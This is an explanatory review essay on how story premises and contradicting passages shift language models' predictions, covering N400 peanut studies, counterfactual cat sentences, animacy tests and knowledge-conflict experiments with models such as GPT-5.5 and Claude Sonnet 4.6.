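# Can Narrative Context Override the Constraints a Language Model Has Learned?

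## What does it mean for a story to override a learned constraint?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, work by continuing text. A model given the opening "If cats were vegetarians, families would feed their cats with" has to supply the next word. Almost everything people have written about feeding cats favours "fish", but this sentence favours "carrots" because it describes a world in which cats eat no meat. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2022) describes an experiment built from sentences like this one. If the second half instead begins with "In reality", the right answer is "fish", even though the text still mentions vegetarian cats.

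A *learned constraint* is a regularity, such as cats eating fish, that the model acquired in training and that makes some continuations unlikely. The *context* is everything the model can read when it predicts the next word: the user's prompt, any accompanying documents, and whatever the model has already written. An *override*, which can be good or bad, happens when the context makes a continuation likely even though the learned constraint alone would have made it unlikely.

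### How a model picks the next word

Models work on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) gives the example "This is preposterous!", which might become six tokens because "preposterous" splits into three. A typical vocabulary has between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens, and the model gives each one a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picked "all", the probability of "the" is now 0.77. A model that writes this way, one token at a time from left to right, is *autoregressive*.

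The chance that the continuation starts with "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication works for a continuation of any length. Write x for the prompt and y for the continuation, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and all the tokens before it. This is the chain rule of probability, which is much older than neural language models. *Efficient softmax approximation for GPUs* (2016) credits the rule's use for language to a 1983 paper by Bahl and colleagues.

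In each factor, the terms to the right of the bar are the prompt and the model's own earlier output, with no separate term for memory. Memory (or *parametric knowledge*) is in the function p itself, in the billions of numerical weights set by training. A prompt doesn't change those weights. According to Jurafsky and Martin, it changes only the context and the activity inside the network, and whatever the model picked up from the prompt is gone when the conversation ends. So prompt and training both affect every token, and "context versus memory" is shorthand for comparing what the same weights produce with and without a piece of text. Following a strange premise also takes a lot of ordinary knowledge. The prompt never mentions carrots, for example, and the model gets from "vegetarians" to "carrots" only because its training text linked the two.

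A learned constraint also never amounts to a prohibition. In its last step the network produces a score z for each token and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential of any number is greater than zero, so every string of tokens gets some probability, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) offers a helpful way to picture this. Treat the model's distribution as a mixture, λP* + (1 − λ)Q, where P* is the true distribution of the language, Q is close to uniform, and λ is a number above 0 and at most 1. Unless λ is exactly 1, a word that would never occur in that position still gets a sliver from Q. (The software that picks tokens can throw the sliver away, for instance by considering only the k most probable tokens. Then the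 continuation really cannot appear. But that is a rule of the picking software, and the model did not learn it.)

This suggests measuring a constraint on a scale. For the cats, a natural measure is log p(carrots | x) − log p(fish | x), which is presumably well below zero without the premise. The premise raises this difference, and it overrides the constraint when the difference crosses zero. A model that always prints its most probable token will print "fish" every time when the odds of carrots to fish are 49 to 51, and "carrots" every time when they are 51 to 49. Experiments that look only at printed answers can therefore make a tiny shift look like a complete reversal, or miss a big shift that stops just short of zero.

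Partial shifts do occur in practice. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) gave nine models short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and measured how probable each day was after "To confirm, the meeting is on". The control texts put a dinner, not the meeting, on Thursday, so "Thursday" appeared equally often. In eight of the nine models, the retracted statement still pulled the prediction toward Thursday by 0.6 to 2.3 nats (units of natural logarithm), which means the odds of Thursday against Monday were roughly 1.8 to 10 times those in the control. The ninth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moved the other way. Both days come from the context, so the experiment doesn't test context against what the models learned in training. But it does show that a later sentence can outweigh an earlier one without erasing it, and there is little reason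 to expect a premise to erase what training put into the weights.

### Facts, limits and rules

The simplest learned constraints are facts. In another of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a model trained on enough text will complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" with "Virginia Woolf". A learned fact can even override a direct instruction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports that a model asked for the capital of France and told not to use the word "Paris" will often say it anyway, though the paper's close analysis covers only one small open model.

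Other constraints concern what things can do, or what has to be in place before something can happen. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) gives an example in which someone wants their car washed, the car wash is five minutes away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They should drive, however short the trip, because the car has to be there. If they only want to pick up a gift card at the counter, they should walk. Neither question states that the car must be present to be washed, so the model has to supply this from training. The short distance, which usually goes with walking, favors the wrong answer when the car needs washing.

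The constraints also include rules of inference and probability. "All roses are flowers" and "some flowers fade quickly" do not imply that some roses fade quickly, even if that is true. Similarly, the chance of both rain and a late train cannot exceed the chance of rain.

It helps to distinguish facts, limits and logic because a story can change some more easily than others. One sentence is enough to change a fact. Removing a limit is about as easy (the car drives itself to the car wash), although the reader then has more consequences to work out. Logic is harder to override, because readers need rules of inference to work out what a story implies, and a story that suspended all of them would imply nothing in particular. A story can still include a court where every accusation counts as proof, but readers will use ordinary logic to work out who goes to prison there.

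Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) make a similar distinction in *Task Matters* when they grade the plausibility of a passage that contradicts a model's stored answer. They ask whether the passage fits common knowledge of the world and, separately, whether it respects basic logic. Suppose the stored answer is that a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A passage that attributes the grooves to Mars's gravity would be a plausible contradiction, but one that attributes them to a dance party would not.

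A learned constraint can be false or undesirable. Jurafsky and Martin's list of what a model can learn from text also includes following "The professor said that" with "he". It would do no harm if a story about a female professor overrode this constraint.

### Following a premise, breaking a rule, and mistaking fiction for fact

Suppose a user writes a story in which all cats are vegetarians. One of them, Tom, gets two carrots in the morning and two in the evening. A model that reads this story can do at least three things that people tend to lump together:

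- It continues the story with Tom munching carrots. It has followed a premise that the user asked it to assume.
- It has Tom eating five carrots a day. The premise changed what cats eat and left arithmetic alone, so the model has broken a rule that was still in force.
- The user puts the story aside and asks what to feed the real cat at home, and the model recommends carrots. It has treated the premise as true of the real world.

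(There is also the dull possibility that the model ignores the premise and has Tom eat fish. That isn't an override at all, but it still lets down a user who wanted the story continued.)

A model that says two carrots plus two carrots make five in a story may just be bad at adding. The story has overridden a learned constraint only if the model gets two plus two right outside the story and reliably gets it wrong inside.

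Work on *counterfactuals*, claims about what would have happened if something had been different, explains fairly well how a model should handle a premise like this. *CausalT5k* (2026) breaks the task into steps: infer the hidden state of affairs from what actually happened, change the one thing the premise changes, and work out the consequences while holding fixed whatever the premise doesn't affect. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) separates two difficulties, recognising that the question is now about an altered world and reasoning coherently within that world. A model that feeds Tom fish has failed at the first, and one that counts five carrots has failed at the second. Giving carrots to the real cat is a further mistake that neither category quite covers, because the model failed to recognise that the question was no longer about the altered world.

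A model that follows a story's premise hasn't failed if the user wanted it to do so. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, takes this position in the document it calls Claude's constitution. The honesty norms there apply to *sincere assertions*, in which the speaker vouches for a claim, but not to *performative* ones, in which both sides know the speaker isn't vouching for it. Claude can explain what a tarot card means without taking a position on whether tarot works. Anthropic also lists refusing to engage with clearly hypothetical scenarios or fiction among the behaviors that make a model annoying and less useful.

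Breaking a rule that the story's premise didn't change is nearly always a failure. The exceptions are cases like a comic narrator who can't count, where the bad arithmetic is part of what the user asked for.

Treating the text as true of the real world can be right or wrong, depending on the task. It is wrong for a fairy tale. But if the text is a news report about an election held after the model's training ended, the user wants the model to accept the report over what it learned in training, and a model that kept the two apart would be useless here.

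Sun and colleagues fairly object that most earlier studies only tested tasks in which the model is supposed to rely on the passage. They kept the conflict fixed and varied the instruction. In one condition, the models had to disregard the passage and answer four-option questions from their own knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 89.2% right when the passage agreed with its stored answer, 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. Following the passage counted as an error in this condition, but it would have been correct if the instruction had been to use only the passage.

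### Inside the network

Explaining why a model produces "fish" or "carrots" takes a few technical terms. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it.

*Attention heads* copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the calculation in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*. A head computes a query vector qᵢ for the current position i, and a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ for each position j up to and including i. The score of position j is qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the head passes on the weighted sum of the values. In the cat sentence, a head at the last word can put a high weight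 on "vegetarians" and so influence the prediction of the next word.

Earlier text can also affect the answer indirectly. In the experiment with the corrected meeting, *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* blocked the answer's attention to the Thursday sentence, but in six models the pull toward Thursday remained. It disappeared when the paper also blocked every later position from attending to that sentence. Information about Thursday had been reaching the answer through the words in between, including the correction.

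*Feed-forward layers*, also known as MLPs, transform each position separately. Their formula is FFN(x) = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, where the Ws and bs are learned numbers and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Much of a model's factual recall seems to happen in these layers, and *Understanding LLMs* describes attention heads as moving information and MLPs as storing features. Treating the heads as context and the feed-forward layers as memory is only a first approximation, because training also set the heads' weights and a feed-forward layer operates on whatever the heads have just delivered.

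A *direction* is a line in the space of these internal vectors that tracks a concept. For example, a vector might lie further along it when the text is more fictional. *Steering* means adding a multiple of the direction to the vector, or subtracting it, and checking whether the output changes. This check is needed because a direction can track a concept without affecting the output. Switching components off tests whether they affect the output too. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, looked in three models for components that are more active when a text is more story-like. Disabling selected sets of these components made the models worse at predicting story-like texts in particular, and made the text they generated less story-like.

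### After pretraining

Everything so far would apply to a model fresh from *pretraining*, the stage in which it learns to predict the next token of an enormous body of text. Such a model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early example in which a model, given a prompt to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, responded with another prompt, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. In *post-training*, developers train the model further, first on examples of instructions with good responses, then on people's preferences between pairs of responses, and then on problems with checkable answers. This training changes the weights, so it adds new learned constraints, such as a habit of doing what the user asks. A result from a model without post-training may therefore not apply to a chatbot.

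A *chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A *reasoning model* is one that developers have trained to write a long chain by default, largely with those checkable problems. The formula above covers both. If z is the chain and a is the answer, then p(z, a | x) = p(z | x) · p(a | x, z), so the answer depends on the chain in the same way as it depends on the prompt. If a model first writes "in this story, cats eat only plants", that sentence adds to the context favoring "carrots". A mistake in the chain also becomes part of the context, so the answer depends on it too.

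## Can a short story change what a model expects to happen next?

A story of a few sentences can change what both people and language models expect to happen next, but researchers disagree about why. For example, a story might describe a peanut singing about a girl, then continue with "The peanut was". A reader who keeps track of the situation will expect "in love", because this peanut has feelings. But a reader who noticed only that "singing", "girl" and "crazy about her" tend to appear near "in love" would expect the same ending.

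### The peanut in love

The story comes from *When Peanuts Fall in Love* (2006), in which Nieuwland and Van Berkum played cartoon-like tales to Dutch students while recording the electrical activity of their brains. They studied the N400, a negative swing in voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins. Every content word produces an N400, and it is larger when the word is harder to fit with what came before.

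In the main experiment, 42 students heard 60 stories. Each story had two versions, one ending with something true to the object in real life ("The peanut was salted") and the other with something that fit the story ("The peanut was in love"). "Salted" is a much more ordinary description of a peanut, but after the story it produced a larger N400 than "in love".

In an earlier experiment, students heard a story in which a yacht consulted a psychotherapist, or a control version in which a sailor did. "Yacht" produced a larger N400 than "sailor" in the first sentence, but the difference was gone by the third. The peanut experiment rules out the explanation that the students had just got used to hearing "yacht", because neither "salted" nor "in love" had occurred earlier in the story. Nieuwland and Van Berkum concluded that listeners build a *situation model*, a mental representation of the situation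 a text describes, and that the students' models now contained a peanut with human properties. Almost all the students did report thinking of the objects as cartoon characters.

### What word association can do

Besides repetition, links between individual words are another possible shortcut. Van Berkum (2008) held that such links could not by themselves explain how stories affect the N400. In *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023) tested this claim by running the original Dutch stories through six language models. They used both endings of all 60 stories, once with the whole story and once with the last sentence alone, for a total of 240 texts. In place of the N400 they measured *surprisal*, −log p(word | context), which is high when a model assigns a word a low probability.

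They looked for a *reduction*, in which the story shrinks the advantage that "salted" has when the sentence stands alone, and a *reversal*, in which "in love" becomes the more expected ending. On the scale used earlier for carrots and fish, a reduction is any movement toward "in love", and a reversal crosses zero. All six models showed the reduction. Two of them, both Dutch versions of GPT-2, also showed a clear reversal. In the other four, the story removed the advantage of "salted" but did not give "in love" a statistically reliable lead.

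A method much simpler than a language model produced the more damaging result for the situation-model account. A *word vector* in this experiment is a fixed list of numbers for each word, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Michaelov and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the words before the ending and measured how far this average was from "salted" and from "in love". Averaging ignores word order, so "the peanut sang about the girl" and "the girl sang about the peanut" have the same average, and the method cannot represent who is in love with whom. Yet two of the three sets of word vectors produced the full reversal, and the third produced the reduction.

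So the peanut effect doesn't require a situation model, in machines or in people, though people may still have one. Someone who follows the peanut's feelings will also expect "in love", so the stories don't distinguish between the two accounts.

To separate the effects of the situation and of word associations, a story has to change the situation while leaving the associations alone. Werning and Cosentino (2017), in *The Interaction of Bayesian Pragmatics and Lexical Semantics in Linguistic Interpretation*, tried this with Italian speakers. In one story, Clare gets a funnel for a chemistry experiment. In another, she glues a funnel to the wall with the narrow end facing outward. In both, she then uses the funnel either to pour water or to hang up her coat. By a standard word-vector measure, the verbs were about equally similar to the two contexts, so if only word associations mattered, the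 change of story should have had no effect. But in the glued-funnel story, the N400 for "hang" fell from 1.67 to 0.88 microvolts and the N400 for "pour" rose from 0.64 to 1.15.

This is decent evidence that people use more than association. It isn't conclusive, because the similarity scores came from English translations of the Italian, and a better measure might have found a difference. The story also didn't produce a reversal, since "hang" did not become reliably easier than "pour".

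### Oars, diamonds and telephones

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, ran a broader set of tests on how ten English models handle *animacy*, whether something is alive and sentient. They started with ordinary cases, where a model should prefer "Naomi had cleaned a fork" to "That book had cleaned a fork". The models chose correctly more than 80% of the time on pairs like this, and some did better than people. But a model could do this by learning which verbs usually go with "book", without representing whether a particular book is alive.

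They then tested models on English translations of the Dutch stories. When an oar talks to a nurse about its boating accident, models give "oar" a very low probability at first and a much higher one by the third mention. By that point, people had stopped reacting differently to the object and the person, but only the largest of the models matched this result. In another story, a diamond tells a girl that he likes to eat erasers. Large models gave "foolish" a higher probability than "valuable" as a description of such characters in over 90% of the stories. When given only "The diamond was quite", with no story, they gave "valuable" the higher probability.

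Those are full reversals, but they have the same problem as the peanut, as Hanna and colleagues acknowledge. The models might be copying repeated words or responding to the context while ignoring the diamond. So they cut the story down to one verb, in 10,000 sentences such as "The chair spoke and began to". They compared a model's predictions for the next word with its predictions after "The chair began to" and after the same words about a person. The comparison used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

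D(A‖O) = Σ A(w) log [A(w) / O(w)]

Here A(w) is the probability of word w after the sentence about a person, O(w) is its probability after the sentence about the talking chair, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical.

Adding the verb moved every model toward the predictions it makes for people. In the OPT models, which Meta released in 2022, predictions for the talking chair were closer to those for a person than to those for an ordinary chair. But the effect was very uneven. The most likely words after "The kilt commented and started to" included "walk" and "laugh", while the top word after "The telephone sighed and began to" was "ring".

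With only one verb, little romantic vocabulary can accumulate. But "spoke" is itself associated with people, so association could also explain this result.

### Vegetarian cats

Settling the dispute therefore requires a test that keeps the associated words the same but changes the right answer. Li and colleagues do this with sentences about cats. After the opening "If cats had liked vegetables, they would be cheaper to keep", the right answer is "carrots", and adding "In reality" after that opening changes it back to "fish". The experiment also has two baselines. With no context, "Families would feed their cats with" shows which word is more likely by default. An opening about the real world ("Because cats like meat, they are expensive to keep") shows whether the model can use context that agrees with what it has learned.

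Li and colleagues adapted a small set of items from a psychology experiment and generated another 10,720. The table gives the percentage of generated items in which each model preferred the counterfactual word ("carrots" in this example).

| Model | No context | Real world | Counterfactual | Counterfactual, then "In reality" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 31.5 | 29.5 | 53.7 | 51.9 |
| GPT-3 | 14.7 | 2.5 | 71.3 | 28.0 |
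| BERT | 35.2 | 14.3 | 34.2 | 39.4 |
| RoBERTa | 47.2 | 26.5 | 61.4 | 57.3 |
| MPNet | 36.6 | 15.6 | 66.9 | 58.1 |

(The last three models learned to fill gaps using the text on both sides, so they are not autoregressive.)

The fourth column removes most of the evidence in the third that four of the five models had some grasp of the imaginary world. GPT-2 chose "carrots" about half the time whether or not the text had returned to reality, as one would expect if it were responding only to the word "vegetables". Only GPT-3 changed its answers substantially, and even its rate fell only from 68.8% to 56.2% on the small set, so it was still wrong more often than right.

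A harder version replaces the cats with an unspecified pet, so that world knowledge doesn't help. The opening is "If the pet had loved vegetables, it would be very surprising", and the next sentence starts with "In fact". A reader infers that the pet doesn't love vegetables, which favors "fish". GPT-3 preferred "fish" in 73.8% of the generated items without the opening sentence, but in only 47.6% with it. The opening made "fish" less likely, even though its meaning supports "fish", because it contained the word "vegetables". The grammar still had some effect, since GPT-3 preferred "fish" even less often, in 32.2% of items, when the opening was "Because the pet loved vegetables".

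Li and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that GPT-3 had both the strongest default preference for the facts, such as cats eating fish, and the largest swing toward the counterfactual. That comparison is weak with only five models, and in the generated items the other four don't consistently follow the pattern. But the pattern also held across individual items, where a stronger default preference for the true answer went with more success in the counterfactual. Li and colleagues suggest that a model whose training text often states a fact has probably also been trained on text that imagines it otherwise. Another possibility is that a model that has learned more about what cats eat has also learned more about what vegetarians eat, and it needs both to predict "carrots".

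These scores are out of date. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and a current chatbot would presumably finish the cat sentence correctly. The sentences also take only a step or two of reasoning, so they don't test whether a model can follow a premise through a longer chain.

Later work again found that related words sway models. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) compared words that would make an event impossible with words that would make it merely odd. When only the impossible word was related to the event, models rated it as more likely than the possible one over half the time, in both languages tested. *Shades of Zero* (2025) points out that an impossible event can be very predictable in fiction or metaphor, so this preference isn't always a mistake.

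Even GPT-2 also draws on more than the individual words in a text. Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*, used GPT-2's surprisal to predict how long people spend on each word of a text. They then hid who was who in the earlier text by replacing every person or thing mentioned more than once with a pronoun ("He leered at him"). With the longest contexts, GPT-2's predictive power fell by 16.5% to 42.4%. Replacing a similar number of words for things mentioned only once usually reduced it less in the longer texts.

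That suggests GPT-2 benefits from the links between mentions of the same character. But removing a name also removes the chance to predict it by simple repetition, which may account for part of the drop. Kajikawa and colleagues say the result doesn't establish that models and people build the same kind of representation.

### The cheeseburger-eating vegetarian

*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models in a different way, with a story that sets up a constraint and later breaks it. Mary orders a cheeseburger and fries in both versions of the story, but in one she has been a strict vegetarian for ten years, and in the other she never worries about her diet. Ordering a cheeseburger is ordinary, so a model can spot the problem only by using the earlier information about Mary.

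De Langis and colleagues gave 25 such pairs to six open models from the Llama and Qwen families, including two small reasoning models. On average, every model gave the critical sentence a lower probability when it contradicted the story. The researchers also trained *probes*, simple classifiers used to predict a property from a model's internal activations. At the end of the critical sentence, the probes distinguished incoherent stories from coherent ones with 80% to 96% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. By the end of the story, their accuracy had fallen to between 60% and 82%.

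The models' own ratings were much worse. On a seven-point scale of coherence, Qwen2.5-7B gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 and the incoherent ones 6.61. Llama 3.1 70B separated them best, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61, but even the lower average was on the coherent side of neutral. Writing out a chain of thought didn't reliably help. The output of Qwen3-8B, one of the reasoning models, raised a man's exercising before and after his walks as a possible inconsistency.

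The probes probably picked up something closer to "this is unexpected" than to "this can't be true of Mary", so their accuracy doesn't show that the models detect the contradiction and fail to report it. De Langis and colleagues checked this with a third version of the stories, which contains the same apparent clash and then explains it away. Mary's friend Joan overheard people discussing a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumed that they meant Mary, so the cheeseburger is surprising to Joan but coherent. If the probes had been detecting incoherence, they should have distinguished this version from the contradictory one. Their accuracy was between 41% and 64%, even though each score came from whichever layer did best, compared with 80% to 92% for the original pairs. This result would also be expected if much of the signal came from "vegetarian" and "cheeseburger" appearing in the same story,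 since the explained version contains both words too.

The models were also more sensitive to clashes with a setting, such as a rainstorm in the desert, than to clashes with a character's traits. Human reading times showed no such difference. The models seem to rely on general knowledge more than human readers do, since they learned what to expect of deserts in training but learned of Mary's diet only from the story. The samples are small, and none of the models is a leading commercial one. The two largest models did better than the small ones on most measures, so today's best models may well do better still.

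### Components that make text story-like

Nieuwland and Van Berkum suspected that listeners in their experiments accepted a weeping yacht partly because they recognised a genre in which such things happen. If models do something similar, the components that Liu and colleagues identified in October 2026 would be a natural place to look for it.

The strongest effects in that work came from features found with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activity of 1,211 of these features, about 0.1% of the total, rose and fell with how story-like a text was. Liu and colleagues judged this by the text's characters, sequence of events and setting. When prompted for a story about repairing a bicycle, the intact model generated one about a rider who swerves to avoid a car and hits a pothole.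 When the features most closely tied to characters were disabled, the output was an explanation that repairing a bicycle takes patience.

Disabling the full set also hurt the model's ability to choose the sensible ending of a four-sentence story. Accuracy in English fell 6.4 percentage points more in Llama, and 9.1 more in Gemma-2-2B, than it did after disabling the same number of random features. Accuracy on elementary science questions showed no comparable loss. So the features contribute to following a story as well as to making the output sound like one. They vary, though, and the automatically written descriptions of some of them mention only punctuation and sentence endings.

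Liu and colleagues did not test a story that conflicts with world knowledge. An obvious next experiment would be to disable these features while a model processes the singing peanut story, and see whether it again predicts "salted". If it did, recognising the genre would be part of how the story overrides world knowledge. If the model still predicted "in love", the words about singing and girls would look like the better explanation.

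## When a text contradicts what a model remembers, which one wins?

A chatbot that searches the web before it answers will sometimes find a page that contradicts what it learned in training. Unlike a story about a peanut in love, the page makes a claim about the real world, and the model has to follow the page, follow its memory, or avoid choosing.

Early experiments on such conflicts seemed to give opposite results. In one, models often gave the answer they had learned instead of the one in the text. In another, they nearly always gave the text's answer.

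### Swapped names and invented passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, made their conflicts by swapping names. They took a question such as "Who did US fight in world war 1?", found a passage containing the answer, and replaced every "Germany" with, for example, "Taiwan". Their main model was a version of T5, which predates today's chatbots and which they had trained further to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They kept only the questions that the model got right with the original passage, and then computed a *memorization ratio*:

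M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

Here pₒ is how often the model still gives the original answer (Germany) and pₛ is how often it gives the substitute (Taiwan). The ratio excludes answers that match neither.

The ratio was 29.5% on questions from the model's own training set, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never come up in that training. The second figure is hard to interpret because questions counted whether or not the model knew an answer without the passage, so in some cases it may have had nothing to remember.

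In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that replacing names in a passage makes it too easy for a model to dismiss. In their example passage, London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", which the rest of the passage supports.

So the researchers had passages written from scratch. They first asked each model a question with no text and recorded its answer and explanation. They then picked a contrary answer and had ChatGPT make up realistic evidence for it. One passage, for instance, makes Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites a government website and puts the royal palace in the city. They discarded cases where the passage didn't support the contrary answer or where a model changed its answer after seeing its own explanation. Finally, each model read the invented passage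 and chose between its remembered answer, the contrary answer and "Uncertain".

On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works, ChatGPT's memorization ratio was 3.7%. This means that when it gave either the answer it remembered or the contrary answer in the text, it gave the text's answer about 96% of the time. Results varied widely across the other seven models and on a second set of questions that need several steps of reasoning.

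Jeripity Venkata's *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) overstates the disagreement. It contrasts the 96% with a finding, attributed to Longpre and colleagues, that models kept the remembered answer about 47% of the time. Longpre and colleagues' paper contains no such result, and the headline figure on their conference poster is 29.5%. (The 47.5% in their paper is the share of made-up answers in a sample of 40 that matched neither name.) *Three Regimes* also describes a gap of 49 percentage points, which comes from subtracting a rate of keeping the remembered answer from a rate of abandoning it. Measured by the same ratio, the two results are 29.5% and 3.7%, and they come from different kinds of models answering different questions.

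Xie and colleagues found that the same models resisted the name-swapped passages but accepted the invented ones. Coherence is a plausible reason, though the invented passages also argued for their claims, which the name-swapped passages did not. Even fluent arguments sometimes failed, in some cases because they contradicted common sense, such as a passage explaining that snow is black.

### Three situations

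Jeripity Venkata's own proposal is that researchers have been comparing three different situations, which the paper calls *regimes*, and that a different factor matters most in each:

- The model sees one contrary document and nothing else. What matters most is the quality of the document.
- The model's own answer is also in play, perhaps because the model has already given it. What matters most is how well the model knows the fact.
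- The instructions settle which source to use. What matters most is the instructions.

To test this, Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions from PopQA and divided them into three equal groups by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. The least popular group ranged from 27 to 373 views and the most popular from 2,893 to 492,490. Each question came with one sentence asserting a false answer of the right type. For the question of who directed the obscure film *Supercock*, the sentence was "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." The correct answer is Gus Trikonis.

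Three of the five models were commercial (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the other two, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, have downloadable weights. All five were in use when the study appeared in May 2026, but they are no longer the newest. Each model first answered every question with no added text. After that, the prompts differed as follows:

- *Lone sentence*: the false sentence, then the question.
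- *Reported answer*: the same, but the user starts by telling the model what it said earlier.
- *Earlier turn*: the model sees a conversation in which it has already answered the question. The user then writes "New source disagrees", gives the false sentence and asks again.
- *Own knowledge*: an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge and not from the document, with a warning that the document may contain errors. This test used only 100 of the questions.

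The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone sentence | 99.1 | 98.4 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 84.7 |
| Reported answer | 94.2 | 98.2 | 97.1 | 80.2 | 70.0 |
| Earlier turn | 85.1 | 84.0 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 72.5 |
| Own knowledge | 7.6 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 70.8 | 50.6 |

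In the first row, even a single unsupported sentence could change a model's answer. But these models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly on their own. A model that would otherwise be guessing loses little by accepting the sentence, so not every case in that row is an override of something the model knew.

### Does it help if the model has already answered?

Claude followed the sentence 99.1% of the time when it appeared alone, but 85.1% of the time when Claude's own answer was already in the conversation. GPT-5.5 fell from 98.4% to 84.0%, and Gemini hardly changed. DeepSeek changed the most, but when its own answer was already in the conversation, a quarter of its new answers matched neither source, so it kept its original answer only about a fifth of the time.

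Jeripity Venkata's explanation is that, at least for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, a report of what the model said earlier is just one more claim from the user, while the model's own words in the conversation create a real conflict. That could be right, but the earlier-turn prompt was also the only one of the two to include "New source disagrees", which draws attention to the conflict and to the source's reliability. The experiment can't separate the effect of those three words from the effect of having answered. The explanation also doesn't fit Llama well, since Llama followed the sentence slightly more often in the earlier-turn condition than when the user reported its answer.

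Xie and colleagues instead showed ChatGPT its own explanation of the remembered answer alongside the invented passage. It then chose the remembered answer 42.7% of the time, compared with about 4% when it saw the invented passage alone. When they replaced the invented passage with a bare statement of its answer, ChatGPT's choice of that answer fell from 56.7% to 18.8%. Replacing ChatGPT's explanation in the same way changed almost nothing, so only the contrary answer needed a supporting argument.

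Two quite different methods show that a model is less likely to follow a text when the model's own answer is also in the context. It is a little odd to call this memory beating context, because by then the remembered answer is part of the context too.

### Famous facts and obscure ones

In the earlier-turn condition, models followed the false sentence less often when it contradicted a famous fact than when it contradicted an obscure one. Claude followed it on 95.3% of the least popular questions and 71.7% of the most popular. The corresponding rates were 94.6% and 71.0% for GPT-5.5, and 84.6% and 53.8% for Llama. For Gemini, the difference was only 1.5 percentage points.

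Jeripity Venkata summarised this with a *logistic regression*, which relates the odds of following the sentence to the number of page views, v:

log(odds) = α + β log(v + 1)

Odds are the probability of following the text divided by the probability of not following it, so a 95% probability is odds of 19 to 1. The coefficient β is the change in the log odds when log popularity rises by one. It was about −0.38 for both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek. Each one-unit rise in log popularity therefore multiplies the odds of following the text by exp(−0.38), or about 0.68, which cuts them by roughly a third.

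If the logarithm is natural, as is usual in these regressions, one unit of popularity means about 2.7 times as many page views. If a model follows the sentence 95% of the time on a given question, one more unit lowers the odds from 19 to about 13, or 93%. With a hundred times as many views, the odds drop to about 3.3, or 77%. The same one-unit step would take a model from 50% down to 41%, because a fixed shift in the log odds changes a probability near 50% more than one near 100%.

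Across the five models, β ranged from −0.38 to −0.50, and all five were statistically significant. Gemini's result was the least robust, losing significance when the analysis counted answers that matched neither source as a third category.

Page views are an imperfect proxy for how often the fact appeared in the training data. Models are also more likely to have learned the answer to a popular question, and the regression doesn't control for that. When the user reported Llama's earlier answer, the model followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. The differences for the other models were much smaller and not statistically significant. Still, some of the popularity effect may reflect the difference between learned answers and guesses.

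Another problem is that the false answers were chosen at random, so some were absurd. One sentence named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Another named John Farrow, who died decades before *Breaking Bad* began, as its director. A model has probably learned more facts about famous subjects that could expose this kind of mistake, even if it can't produce the right answer. When Jeripity Venkata dropped the 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the lone sentence, including some with implausible false answers, the popularity effect weakened but remained significant.

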